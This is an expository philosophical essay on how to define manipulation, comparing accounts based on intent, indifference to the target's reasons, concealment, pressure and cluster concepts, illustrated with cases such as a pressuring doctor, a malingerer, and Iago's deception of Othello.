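# Definitions of manipulation: intent, carelessness about reasons, and concealment

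## Manipulation and the three disputed conditions

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do, believe or feel something without convincing or forcing them. People complain of it in families, shops and election campaigns, and more recently in software. Philosophers began to write about it as a distinct subject around the end of the 1970s. They agree on many examples but disagree about what makes them manipulative.

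Suppose that Tonya plans to take a job in another city, and her friend Irving wants her to stay. He has given her his reasons, but they have not persuaded her. He could now charm her so that she wants to please him, exaggerate the drawbacks of the new city, make her feel guilty about leaving, or bring the matter up every day until she gives in. He could also let her know that he will sulk if she goes, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. The characters and tactics come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which lists ten such tactics but does not specify what Tonya is deciding. One could reasonably call any of them manipulation, though details may change the verdict. If Tonya's plan were seriously wrong because she would be deserting a sick child, making her feel guilty might not be manipulative.

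In what follows Irving is the *influencer* and Tonya the *target*, whatever words a particular author prefers.

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, uses two cases to distinguish manipulation from better-known forms of influence. Cody uses *coercion* when he tells Valerie to hand over her money or lose her life, a threat that it would be unreasonable to expect her to resist. Rick, who works for a charity, uses *rational persuasion* when he gives Valerie what he takes to be good moral reasons to donate, so that she will act on them. Both men want her money, but neither is trying to manipulate her.

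Defining manipulation as any influence other than coercion and persuasion may include too much. A man who puts on cologne before a date hopes to attract someone without prompting any reflection on the cologne, and Todd expects that many people will be reluctant to call this manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that such a definition is only as clear as the notions of coercion and persuasion, and they think philosophers understand neither very well as a type of influence.

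Some writers place persuasion, manipulation and coercion on a scale of increasing pressure, with none in persuasion and the most in coercion. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* instead distinguishes them by the role reasons play. A persuader wants the target to see her reasons. A robber also depends on reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim good reason to comply. A manipulator appeals to reasons only when that happens to work. On this view, manipulation is not a milder form of coercion, because it need not rely on the target's grasp of reasons as coercion does.

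### What manipulation is and when it is wrong

The encyclopedia separates an *identification question* (which influences are manipulative?) from an *evaluation question* (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives a theory of manipulation much the same two tasks. The subject here is identification, and the ethics of manipulation comes in only where it affects the definition. For example, anyone who defines manipulation as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that the man with the cologne acts wrongly.

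Some definitions answer both questions at once. A *moralised* definition makes manipulation wrong by definition, just as murder is by definition wrongful killing. This fits the way people talk, since someone who says that Irving manipulated Tonya is usually criticising him. The philosopher Allen Wood objects that a moralised definition makes the word less useful for explaining why something is wrong. "It manipulates its users" sounds like an informative answer to the question of what is wrong with a social media platform. If "manipulates" just meant "influences wrongly", we would learn little more from that answer than that the platform does wrong. Wood also describes a politician whom we might well applaud for skilfully manipulating a heckler into silence instead of calling security.

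Defenders of a moralised definition can reply that the word has another sense when a scientist "manipulates" variables. They can also say that an act may be bad in one respect and right overall, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. Whether the interrogator is a counterexample depends on what "wrong" means in the definition. The case seems to refute a definition on which manipulation is wrong all things considered, but it does little to weaken one on which there is only something to be said against manipulation.

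Like Wood, most philosophers prefer to leave "wrong" out of the definition, and they seem right to do so for the identification question. Two people who disagree about whether parents may steer a toddler by whatever works may still want to agree on whether the parents are manipulating the child. A definition without the word "wrong" can still help explain why manipulation has a bad name, for instance by mentioning deception, which people have independent reasons to dislike.

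Writers on free will also use "manipulation" for much more drastic cases, such as neuroscientists controlling a man's desires through a chip in his brain. Those cases are not discussed below.

### Conditions and counterexamples

Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation by looking for cases that it gets wrong. The method relies on two notions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains with an elephant. If every elephant has a trunk, knowing that Nellie is an elephant is enough to know that she has a trunk, so being an elephant is *sufficient* for having a trunk. It also follows that nothing without a trunk is an elephant, so having a trunk is *necessary* for being an elephant. A traditional definition lists conditions that are each necessary for manipulation and together sufficient for it.

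One proposal defines manipulation as hidden influence. Hiding is not necessary if someone can manipulate without hiding anything, and it is not sufficient if some hidden influence is not manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives an example of the second kind. You do not notice what a nurse does while assisting in an operation on you, but the nurse is not manipulating you.

Another proposal defines manipulation as influencing what people do by deceiving them, but this may be too broad. Todd adapts a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road deceives travellers bound for Pinsk into driving to Minsk, because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. Todd's intuition is that this does not rise to the level of manipulation.

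The test works only for readers who share the intuition. Someone defending a definition can always reply that the critic has misclassified the case, or that the supposedly missing feature is present. For example, defenders of the hidden-influence view can say that an open guilt trip is mild coercion rather than manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk raise a more general worry that these intuitions may reflect the habits of philosophers from rich, educated, Western societies. Surveying other people might help, unless manipulation turns out to be a technical concept that takes some expertise to apply.

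Manipulation may also have no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and people may apply the word by resemblance to clear examples. The cases would still be useful, just as geologists can study mountains without an exact definition of one. But a single counterexample will seldom settle whether a definition is right. It counts most when nearly everyone classifies the case the same way and defenders of the definition can respond only by giving the case a different label.

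### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

All the main accounts mention reasons, and the word has two senses. A *justifying* reason, which philosophers more often call "normative", counts in favour of an act. A *motivating* reason is one for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a justifying reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, but it does not give her, as Chancellor, a justifying reason to introduce the tax.

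People can also have reasons they know nothing about. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) gives the example of a man jumping into a canal. If the canal is frozen, he has a reason not to jump, but it does not move him if he has not noticed the ice.

Likewise, if rents in the new city are twice what Tonya pays now, that is a reason for her not to move, whether or not she has looked them up. If Irving invents a crime wave and she stays because of it, her motivating reason does not justify staying. His threat to sulk is harder to classify. If he really will become unbearable, keeping the peace is a real reason to stay, and one that he created. Jongepier and Klenk point out that pressure often works this way, which is a problem for the idea that manipulators always supply bad reasons.

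Irving has motives for wanting Tonya to stay, and Tonya has reasons that bear on whether she should. In what follows, "the target's reasons" means the considerations that actually favour her acting, thinking or feeling in some way, not the influencer's motives.

### Intent, carelessness and concealment

Three conditions are in dispute, and each has defenders who think that an influence cannot be manipulative without it.

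One disputed condition is *intent*, which comes in different strengths. On the weakest version, a manipulator must be able to form intentions and must act on them. On stronger versions, the manipulator must intend something in particular, such as that the target go astray in what she believes, wants or feels. If Irving invents a crime wave to frighten Tonya, he meets both requirements. If he sulks because he is hurt, with a half-formed hope that it will keep her at home, it is much less clear that he meets the stronger one.

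Software raises the question of whether even the weak version is too strict. A recommender system is a program that selects what a user sees next, and Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) describes YouTube's as built to maximise the time that people spend on the site. Its effect on them is not accidental, even if nobody intended any particular recommendation. The term *directed influence* covers both this case and Irving's. It means influence that is not accidental, either because someone aims at its effect or because a process selected it for that effect.

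Klenk defends the condition of *carelessness about the target's reasons*. On his view, manipulators choose a method because it works, without regard to whether it reveals to the target the reasons she has. A manipulator may still plan for months. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk came to regret the term "careless" because it suggested lazy people, when the familiar image is of a clever schemer, and he now speaks of indifference. The condition also doesn't imply ill will. Irving may sincerely believe that Tonya has excellent reasons to stay, and care a great deal about her, and still nag her because nagging gets results.

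The remaining condition is *concealment*. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weaknesses in the way people make decisions. The idea has an obvious attraction. Rick and Cody both work in the open, so concealment would separate manipulation from persuasion and from coercion in one go. But "hidden influence" is an incomplete phrase until someone says what is hidden, and there are at least four candidates:

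- **That influence is occurring.** Irving gets a mutual friend to mention, as if by chance, how lonely people are in the new city, and Tonya takes it for small talk.
- **How the influence works.** Tonya knows that Irving is advising her, but does not notice that he describes every option in terms of what she would lose.
- **What the influencer aims at.** Irving says that he only wants her to think it over, when he wants her to turn the job down.
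- **The influencer's own reasons for wanting it.** Irving openly asks her to stay, says that he is thinking of her career, and is in fact thinking of his half of the rent.

A target can know some of these things and miss others, so the hidden-influence view has several versions. A version that requires the target to be unaware of only one of the four, whichever it is, is much easier to defend than one that requires the target to be unaware of the influence itself. Even the less demanding version has trouble with a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. They know that he is trying to influence them, how he is doing it, what he wants, and why.

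The nagging teenager also shows why concealment differs from failing to show the target her reasons. He may hide nothing, yet his twentieth "please" does not help his parents see any reason there may be to buy a phone. Conversely, Irving might hide a motive, his worry about his own rent, while giving Tonya an accurate table of rents in the new city that bears directly on her decision.

In a third variation, easily confused with the other two, Irving knows that the job comes with a housing allowance and keeps quiet about it. He hides one of Tonya's reasons, which is a fact about the job rather than about his attempt to influence her. She may still know that he is trying to influence her, by what means, to what end and from what motive, so none of the four kinds of concealment need be present.

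Klenk's condition is narrower still, because it concerns why the influencer chose the method and not only what the method did. If Irving showed Tonya the rents only because he expected them to sway her, and would have made up worse figures had he thought those more effective, then he was indifferent to her reasons even though he revealed some. If he patiently explains everything but she is too tired to take it in, he has failed to reveal her reasons to her, but he was not indifferent to them. Klenk counts not only arguments but also pictures and displays of emotion as *reason-revealing* if they help the target recognise and respond to reasons that she has.

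Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing concealment from carelessness about reasons. People dislike being left without an understanding of matters that concern their own lives, and defenders of both views can appeal to that dislike. Defenders of the hidden-influence view locate the problem in the target's ignorance of the influence, while Klenk locates it in the influencer's lack of interest in helping the target understand her situation. In many familiar examples, the influencer both hides his methods and ignores the target's reasons, so these examples can't show which view is right. The useful cases are those in which only one of these features is present.

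### Acting manipulatively and being manipulated

A person can act manipulatively once without being a manipulative person. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to go too far in steering other people. She contrasts it with the opposite failing, that of someone who will not even try to stop a drunken guest from driving home. An account of the vice does not automatically determine which single acts are manipulative. For example, someone who keeps pressing sound arguments on a friend after she has asked him to stop goes too far in steering her, but he does not seem to be manipulating her.

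A person can also act manipulatively without succeeding, as when Irving tries to guilt-trip Tonya and she laughs at the attempt. What happens in the target when an attempt succeeds is a separate and difficult question. In another of Rudinow's cases, a man feigns suicidal intentions to a police officer, who takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. It is natural to say that he manipulated them both, although only the officer formed a false belief.

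Most definitions, including Klenk's, are about manipulative action. Intent and carelessness fit such definitions easily because they are facts about the influencer. Concealment is also a fact about the influencer if he only has to try to hide something, but if he has to succeed, then whether Irving manipulates Tonya depends partly on how observant she is.

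## Pressure and trickery in a hospital: is there one thing to define?

A doctor wants her patient to take a drug he needs, and she makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He is still not convinced that taking it is his best course, but he finds her intimidating and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he takes it. The case comes from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), an influential book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. They place it between persuading the patient with reasons and coercing him, because refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count such in-between cases as manipulation.

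The other hospital case, mentioned above, comes from Rudinow's *Manipulation* (1978). The influencer is a malingerer, someone who pretends to be ill to gain something. He fools the police officer but not the psychiatrist, who must still admit him under the hospital's rules.

Clinicians describe similar situations in *Use of Acute Psychiatric Hospitalisation*, a study of how staff decide on emergency admissions. Participants said that patients sometimes left them little choice by threatening to kill themselves if sent home, and they felt that some of these patients had manipulated them into an admission. Such a threat may be sincere, unlike the malingerer's act.

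The three targets have little in common. The doctor's patient knows what is going on and gives in to pressure. The officer feels no pressure from the malingerer but acts on a false belief. The psychiatrist believes nothing false and, as far as the story goes, isn't intimidated, but she has run out of options. If all three were manipulated, a definition has to be based on something that the doctor and the malingerer both did.

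### Kligman and Culver on pressure

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) proposed a definition that suits the doctor well. The encyclopedia quotes it at length, and most of the definition's clauses matter to the later debate.

The definition describes when an attempt to influence what someone does "takes on a manipulative character". Because it covers attempts, a doctor can have acted manipulatively even if her patient shrugs off her displeasure. The definition's restriction to behaviour is more questionable. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, points out that critics call some films manipulative, though a film may only be trying to make the audience feel something.

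The turning point comes when the influencer's "primary intent is no longer to convince" the target in good faith. "No longer" fits a doctor who first explains what the drug does and then uses displeasure when the explanation fails. "Primary" allows for mixed motives. She may still hope that the patient will see the point of the drug, as long as that is not her main aim. Even she may find it hard to tell which intention is the main one.

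On this account, good-faith persuasion means showing the target that what the influencer wants fits the target's own rational assessment of the outcomes. If the patient minds the side effects more than he values a few extra years, a doctor who wants to convince him has to argue from those priorities, not from what she would want in his place.

The manipulator tries instead to "procure or engineer the needed assent" by applying pressure "in a deliberate and calculated way". This part of the definition requires a fairly strong form of intent. A doctor who says she is upset because she is candid, or because she can't help it, is not manipulating her patient. Faden, Beauchamp and King tell us that their doctor made her feelings clear and the patient gave in, but not whether she mentioned them in order to make him give in. Under this definition, two doctors could say the same words with the same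 effect, and only one of them would be manipulating her patient.

Finally, the pressure bears on what the influencer "presumes to be the manipulable features" of the target's motivation. "Presumes" again makes the definition depend on the influencer's state of mind. The doctor has to think that her patient hates to displease people, and she may be wrong. "Manipulable" is more troublesome, because it makes the definition circular unless there is some other way to identify the manipulable features. Fear of disapproval and a tender conscience are obvious candidates, but both also play a respectable part in ordinary decisions. It is sensible, for example, to want to get on with one's doctor.

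None of these clauses requires concealment. The doctor could say, "I will be upset, and I am telling you this so that you'll take the drug." The patient would know that she was influencing him, how, and why, yet she would still meet Kligman and Culver's conditions. Defenders of the hidden-influence view must either deny that this is manipulation or identify something she has concealed.

Kligman and Culver distinguish this kind of pressure from coercion by the strength of the incentives. Their test is much like the one that made Cody's threat coercive, except that it depends on what any rational person could reasonably be expected to resist, not on what this patient can resist. Even if an unusually timid man found the doctor's displeasure unbearable, she would still be manipulating him rather than coercing him.

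### The spectrum of force

A definition of this sort suggests a single scale, with the doctor somewhere in the middle. Joel Feinberg (1989) describes such a scale, which he calls a spectrum of force. It runs from compulsion through compulsive pressure, coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. Feinberg puts the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation and persuasion, so some manipulation could count as forcing.

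Cohen doubts that pressure sorts the cases in this way. He compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who likes to toy with people and offers you a million dollars for them. You may well find the offer harder to resist than the threat, yet the threat is coercive, while Cohen expects people to see the offer as manipulative. You can doubt that the offer is manipulation and still accept his point, because he only needs an influence that is stronger than a coercive one but isn't itself coercive.

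The rich man's offer is also a problem for Kligman and Culver. If "incentives" covers offers as well as threats, the offer would count as coercion, since it would surely be unreasonable to expect a rational person to keep the shoes. They could reply that only threats coerce. But then coercion would differ from manipulation in more than strength, and the two would no longer fit on a single scale.

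Even a single scale would leave open where coercion begins. It could begin where the pressure becomes irresistible, or where responsibility for the act passes to the influencer, and Cohen sees no reason to expect these points to coincide. He also gives the example of someone who says, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on how the two people understand each other, this may be a reminder of a choice's consequences, a way of exerting pressure, or outright intimidation. These readings seem to differ in more than the amount of pressure.

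Faden, Beauchamp and King face a different problem because their middle category is too broad. In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) summarises their definition of manipulation as non-rational but non-coercive influence that alters either the choices a person has or how she perceives them. The doctor alters her patient's choices by attaching a bad consequence to refusal, and the malingerer alters the officer's perception. But a professor who offers extra credit to students who attend a lecture also alters their choices. Blumenthal-Barby objects that most people would not describe this, or flattering a tired partner to cheer her up, as manipulation.

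The philosopher Joseph Raz draws the boundary differently. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he holds that coercion interferes with people's options, while manipulation leaves their options alone and distorts how they decide. By that test, a doctor whose displeasure is real and who simply makes it a consequence of refusing looks more like a weak coercer than a manipulator. This is a substantive disagreement about the doctor, and measuring the pressure more carefully seems unlikely to resolve it.

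Many examples of manipulation involve no pressure. If I want you to pick a certain option and list it first because people tend to pick what comes first, I am not pressing you to do anything. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that non-coercive pressure is one way of manipulating people. On that view, pressure explains the doctor's case, but the officer's case needs another explanation.

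### Rudinow's "or"

Rudinow's definition covers both. He starts from the proposal that people try to manipulate someone if and only if they try to influence her behaviour by deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness. His final version drops pressure, because he thinks it is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

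Rudinow's account is compatible with Kligman and Culver's claim that a rational person could resist manipulative pressure, if a weakness is whatever makes this target unable to resist pressure that a rational person could resist. The doctor's displeasure would not move everyone, but she is counting on it to move him. Like Kligman and Culver, Rudinow considers what the influencer supposes about the target, and neither account requires the influencer to hide that supposition.

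Both parts of the definition face counterexamples. Deception does not seem to be enough for manipulation, as Rudinow's own story of the drivers bound for Pinsk already suggested. Cohen adds the case of a grumpy man who is asked by a stranger whether this street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but he is afraid of a conversation, so he says he has no idea and the stranger walks on. He lies to affect what the stranger does, but he gives no thought to how the stranger's mind works and has no plan to use him. Cohen concludes that the man lied without manipulating anyone. This seems right, although people who think of lying as the simplest form of manipulation will not be persuaded.

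The psychiatrist is a difficult case for the other part. She isn't deceived, so the malingerer must be playing on a weakness of hers. She follows the rules of her job, which leaves her unable to turn him away. One could call that a weakness, but then any firm commitment would be a weakness as soon as someone made use of it.

One could respond that the malingerer did not manipulate the psychiatrist herself. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, hesitates to apply the word to Rudinow's cases and suggests "maneuvering" or "railroading" instead, because the influencer changes the victim's circumstances rather than the victim. He compares the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse.

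Barnhill makes a similar but slightly different distinction. For her, *manipulating a person* means making her respond in a less than ideal way, whether by working on her directly or by changing her situation. *Manipulating a situation* means changing it so that the response the influencer wants becomes the ideal one. In her example, you and your partner are arguing about a camping trip you don't want to go on. Your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You agree to go rather than disappoint them, which may well be the right decision now, though it wasn't before your partner asked them.

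On Barnhill's distinction, the malingerer manipulates the officer, who ends up with a false belief, but manipulates only the situation of the psychiatrist, who does what she ought to do under the hospital's rules. The doctor could be manipulating only the patient's situation or the patient himself. If he will depend on her for years and she bears grudges, taking the drug to keep the peace may be sensible. If her displeasure would have passed by the afternoon, he gave it too much weight.

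Cohen objects that the two kinds blend into each other and that ordinary usage covers both. He also thinks it is too late to exclude changes to the situation, because so much recent discussion of manipulation is about how people's surroundings are arranged, such as a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level. This second objection applies less to Barnhill's version, because she counts a change of surroundings as manipulation of a person if it produces a poor response. But she has no account that covers both kinds, and she asks her readers to stop thinking about the camping trip. That makes a definition easier to find, but it leaves out cases that she herself calls manipulation.

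The encyclopedia objects that even if Rudinow's definition picks out exactly the right cases, joining the two forms of manipulation with an "or" doesn't explain what they have in common. A false story and an appeal to a weakness seem to work quite differently, so it is unclear why one word should cover both.

People who complain about the malingerer do not seem to be making two unrelated complaints, one on behalf of the officer and another on behalf of the psychiatrist. This suggests that "manipulation" does not cover both pressure and trickery by accident, the way "bank" covers river banks and savings banks. A definition that joins the two with "or" also helps little with unfamiliar cases. It would exclude a new tactic that is neither deceptive nor aimed at a weakness, without explaining why those two features were listed. The encyclopedia leaves open that manipulation has two irreducibly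 different forms, but only as a conclusion to reach after a serious search for something that unites them.

Patricia Greenspan (2003) suggests that manipulation is partly coercive and partly deceptive. Manipulators often combine the two, as when a teenager who uses peer pressure also exaggerates how much everyone will disapprove. But the doctor deceives nobody, and someone who merely draws your attention to the wrong thing puts no pressure on you, so the cases can't all be mixtures of the two. Sapir Handelman (2009) describes manipulation as a "weird mixture" of persuasion, coercion and deception. Cohen replies that this tells us little unless we also know which mixtures are manipulative and why.

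### Ackerman's list

Felicia Ackerman (1995), in *The Concept of Manipulativeness*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the variety of cases. After giving counterexamples to several definitions, she suggests that the concept has *combinatorial vagueness*. This means that many different conditions bear on whether the word applies, and no sharp line separates the combinations that are enough from those that are not. Ordinary vagueness can involve a single scale. Whether someone is "tall", for example, depends only on height, but there is no exact height at which people become tall.

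According to Barnhill, Ackerman's conditions are these:

- **How the influencer goes about it:** influence, shrewdness, deviousness, indirect means, artfulness, subtlety, deceptiveness, and falsifying or leaving out information.
- **What it does to the target:** inhibiting rational deliberation, playing on non-rational impulses, getting her to do something different from what she is already doing, inhibiting what she finds it natural to do or feel, and pressure that makes it awkward to say no.
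- **Motive and morality:** ulterior motives, the aim of benefiting the manipulator, and unethicalness.

The grouping is not Ackerman's, and some items could go elsewhere. On her view, no item is sufficient for manipulation and no single one is necessary, though influence is presumably necessary when the manipulation succeeds. Concealment appears on the list under several names, and pressure is a separate item, so an open guilt trip and a secret trick can both be manipulation without sharing the feature that makes either a good example. The list also includes unethicalness, which would explain why "manipulation" usually sounds like a criticism, even though the criticism seems out of place in some cases.

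The doctor's behavior involves pressure and awkwardness, and perhaps non-rational impulses. She isn't deceptive, and if she wants the patient to get better, she isn't acting for her own benefit. The malingerer's treatment of the officer is deceptive and self-serving, but it doesn't make refusal awkward, because the officer has no wish to refuse a man who seems to be on the brink of suicide. Ackerman can classify both as manipulation. But a critic might reasonably think that she has replaced an "or" between two items with a much longer list, without explaining what the items have in common.

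### Cohen's machine

Cohen agrees with Ackerman that there is no set of necessary and sufficient conditions for manipulation, and he tries to explain how the features on such a list are related. He starts from the fact that argument comes mixed with other kinds of influence. "Go on, do as you said!" may be a command, a plea or a sneer, depending on tone and manner. A speaker who removes all tone and manner becomes hard to understand rather than purely rational. So manipulation cannot simply be all influence other than argument.

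Cohen (2025) argues instead, in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, that the details of an exchange gradually change until people begin to see it as manipulation. There are too many details, interacting in too many ways, for any formula to predict this point. The perception itself constitutes the concept. People perceive one person operating another like a machine, a metaphor that Cohen calls "mechanification".

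Cohen's *Manipulation: The Anatomy* treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, whose instances are related by family resemblance and need not all share any one feature. The more criteria a case meets, the closer it is to a prototype. Two of the ten criteria concern the kind and the intensity of the influencer's intention. The others are getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, acting for the influencer's own sake, making the target a pawn in a grand plan, and a low initial expectation of being influenced in this way.

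Intent and concealment are both among the criteria, so Cohen can agree that each matters while denying that manipulation always requires it. The metaphor also lets him answer the objection about "or", because deceiving people and pressing on their weak points can both be ways of working them from the inside, as one works a machine by its controls.

But if the metaphor is constitutive of the concept, we could turn it back into a definition, on which manipulation is influence aptly seen as operating a person like a machine. Cohen can reply that aptness comes in degrees and that we can't judge it without already having a feel for manipulation. That may be so, but the metaphor by itself doesn't rule out a more informative definition. Noggle starts from nearly the same picture, of a manipulator who adjusts someone's "psychological levers", and defines manipulation by the direction in which the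 levers move.

The appeal to perception seems more doubtful, because people perceive the same conduct differently. In *Persuasion or coercion?*, a study of community mental health care, professionals disagreed about using patients' emotional ties to influence their choices. Some thought it appropriate if it served the patient's interests, others associated it with manipulating the patient's emotional life, and some called it coercive. People may also perceive manipulation for bad reasons. *What is manipulative behavior, anyway?* discusses carers who describe patients with borderline personality disorder as manipulative. Some of the patients may be, but the paper argues that much of the behaviour should be understood differently and that the carers' judgments mix up moral and clinical values.

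If those carers are wrong, there must be something they are wrong about. Cohen could say that a closer look at the ten criteria would correct how they see their patients, but he would then be giving the criteria some authority over the perception. That seems sensible, but it makes the perception less fundamental than he suggests.

### What a cluster view can say about a disputed case

Suppose the patient later accuses his doctor of manipulating him, and she answers that she was only being honest. Someone who treats manipulation as a cluster of features can ask which of them are present and how the case compares with others. The table applies six of Cohen's criteria to the hospital cases, assuming that the doctor spoke up to get her way. The entries are rough, and a defender of the cluster approach might change several of them.

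| Criterion | Doctor and patient | Malingerer and officer | Malingerer and psychiatrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets into the target's head | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Exploits a psychological vulnerability | Yes, fear of displeasing her | Perhaps, concern for a life in danger | No |
| Bypasses or subverts rational control | Partly | Yes, through a false belief | No |
| Not transparent | No | Yes | No |
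| For the influencer's own sake | Not if she wants him well | Yes | Yes |
| Makes the target a pawn in a plan | No | Yes | Yes |

The officer is the clearest victim of manipulation. The cases of the doctor's patient and the psychiatrist are less typical, each in a different way, and philosophers unsurprisingly disagree about both. The comparison also gives the doctor and her patient more to discuss than whether the word "manipulation" applies. They can ask whether she was trying to frighten him, and whether he could see that her displeasure had no bearing on whether the drug would work.

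They cannot tell from the table who is right, because the criteria have no weights and it is unclear whether two strong entries count for more than three weak ones. A cluster theorist may accept this, and say that in some cases there is no fact of the matter beyond how much the case resembles clearer ones. That could be true of the doctor. But the same flexibility makes the view hard to test. A single counterexample can count against Kligman and Culver's account, whereas almost any verdict about almost any case is compatible with a long list of features, none of which is required.

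### Doing without a definition

According to the encyclopedia, Ackerman and Cohen argue on principle that the concept of manipulation has no traditional definition, while other writers have more practical reasons for not waiting for one. Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that philosophers can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill (2022) thinks applied ethicists can often identify the particular feature that led someone to call an influence manipulative, and then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem.

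Blumenthal-Barby had already gone further by proposing that bioethicists drop the label. She would replace it with "nonargumentative influence", which either bypasses a person's reasoning, as when a clinic makes one option the default, or counters it, as when a boss makes employees feel that they ought to have a flu shot. She asks whether the influence blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person is aware of it and of how it works, what the person thinks or would think of it, and what the relationship entitles people to expect. All of these questions apply to the doctor, who openly burdens the option of refusing while the patient relies on her for medical advice. We could form a fairly definite opinion of the doctor's behaviour without deciding whether to call it manipulation.

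The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a right against manipulation in a 2025 book, doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right if it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate. The working definition that Cohen quotes from him counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Courts and regulators would have to work out what "sufficiently" means, and Cohen takes this as a sign that the definition relies on prevailing norms to settle what counts as manipulation.

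These proposals work best where the word "manipulation" can be replaced, and are less useful where a rule already contains it. Many accounts of informed consent say that a patient's consent is valid only if nobody has manipulated it, so anyone applying such a rule to the doctor has to decide whether she manipulated the patient. Faden, Beauchamp and King avoid some of this difficulty by allowing certain kinds of manipulation to be compatible with autonomous choice, depending on how hard they are to resist and how much they interfere with the patient's understanding. But because their category is very wide, they have to rely on these further tests to explain what is wrong with the cases that matter.

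### Why some still look for a definition

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people who tacitly disagree about what "manipulation" means risk arguing past each other when they debate its ethics. This is a reason to want a shared account, though not necessarily a traditional definition. Those who do want a definition can add that past failures are weak evidence against one, because the subject is so young. Cohen also says that a definition of a social phenomenon is not refuted by falling short of necessary and sufficient conditions, since we should expect some vagueness. A definition can be vague where the concept itself is vague. For example, the phrase "unreasonable to expect any rational person not to act" is imprecise, but it still identifies what is in doubt in unclear cases of coercion.

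Barnhill is drawn to Ackerman's view that manipulation is combinatorially vague and says she may yet accept it. She jokes that she will fall back on it when readers produce enough counterexamples to her own definition. For now she keeps looking for a better account, partly because she wants to explain differences between cases that seem very similar. For example, she thinks it is manipulative to bake cookies before showing your house to buyers, knowing that the smell will make them keener, but not to put fresh cookies by a bakery's open window, knowing that the smell will bring people in. A cluster theorist can say that the house case has more of the relevant features, but it would be more satisfying to know which difference matters. One possibility is that passers-by learn something from the smell about what the bakery sells, while buyers learn nothing from it about the house.

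Another option is to give ordinary usage less weight. Noggle lists eight cases, including swindling, sulking and tempting someone who is fasting. He tells readers who would not call them all manipulation that they may treat the word as a technical term for whatever the cases have in common. The test is then whether the term helps people notice morally important features they might have missed. This makes his project less vulnerable to disputes about words, but he still has to show that the cases have something in common.

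Noggle proposes that manipulators try to lead their targets into some kind of mistake. Klenk thinks manipulators share an indifference to whether their methods reveal reasons to the target, and offers this as an improvement on definitions that rely on an "or". Either proposal could cover both the doctor and the malingerer. In the doctor's case, much depends for Noggle on whether the patient was mistaken to give in, and for Klenk on whether the doctor cared if the patient understood why he should take the drug.

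## Iago and Othello: causing faulty beliefs and feelings

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago is angry with his general, Othello, for making another man, Cassio, his lieutenant. In revenge, he convinces Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with Cassio. Othello kills her, discovers that she was faithful, and kills himself. Almost everyone would agree that Iago manipulates Othello, yet he uses almost none of the pressure that the doctor put on her patient.

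Some of what Iago tells Othello is false. He claims, for example, to have heard Cassio murmuring to Desdemona in his sleep. But he also uses the truth, reminding Othello that Desdemona deceived her father when she married. He lets slip a worried remark and then refuses to explain it. He leaves Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's lodgings, and Othello concludes for himself that the two are having an affair.

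These methods change what Othello notices as well as what he believes. Once he is suspicious, he sees evidence everywhere, and when Desdemona asks him to give Cassio his post back, he mistakes her kindness for passion. Iago also manipulates Othello's feelings, warning him against jealousy while giving him more to be jealous about. The rage that follows matters as much as the false belief, since another husband with the same belief might only have sent his wife back to her father.

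### Three psychological levers

Noggle takes such examples to show that a manipulator tries to lead someone astray. He describes beliefs, desires and emotions as the three "levers" by which one person can operate another, each with an ideal setting. In his 1996 paper, he defines a manipulative act as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for states of that kind. Few people's mental states are ideal to begin with, so he adds that trying to make them worse is enough. A belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention that falls short of the relevant ideals is a *faulty mental state*.

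Beliefs should be true, and Iago's story about the sleep-talking is false. But his reminder about Desdemona's father is true, so truth can't be the only ideal. Noggle adds that people should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. Someone tries to make the target violate this ideal by introducing a red herring, hiding the important fact among many others, or collecting for a charity without mentioning how much of the money goes on large salaries for the organisers.

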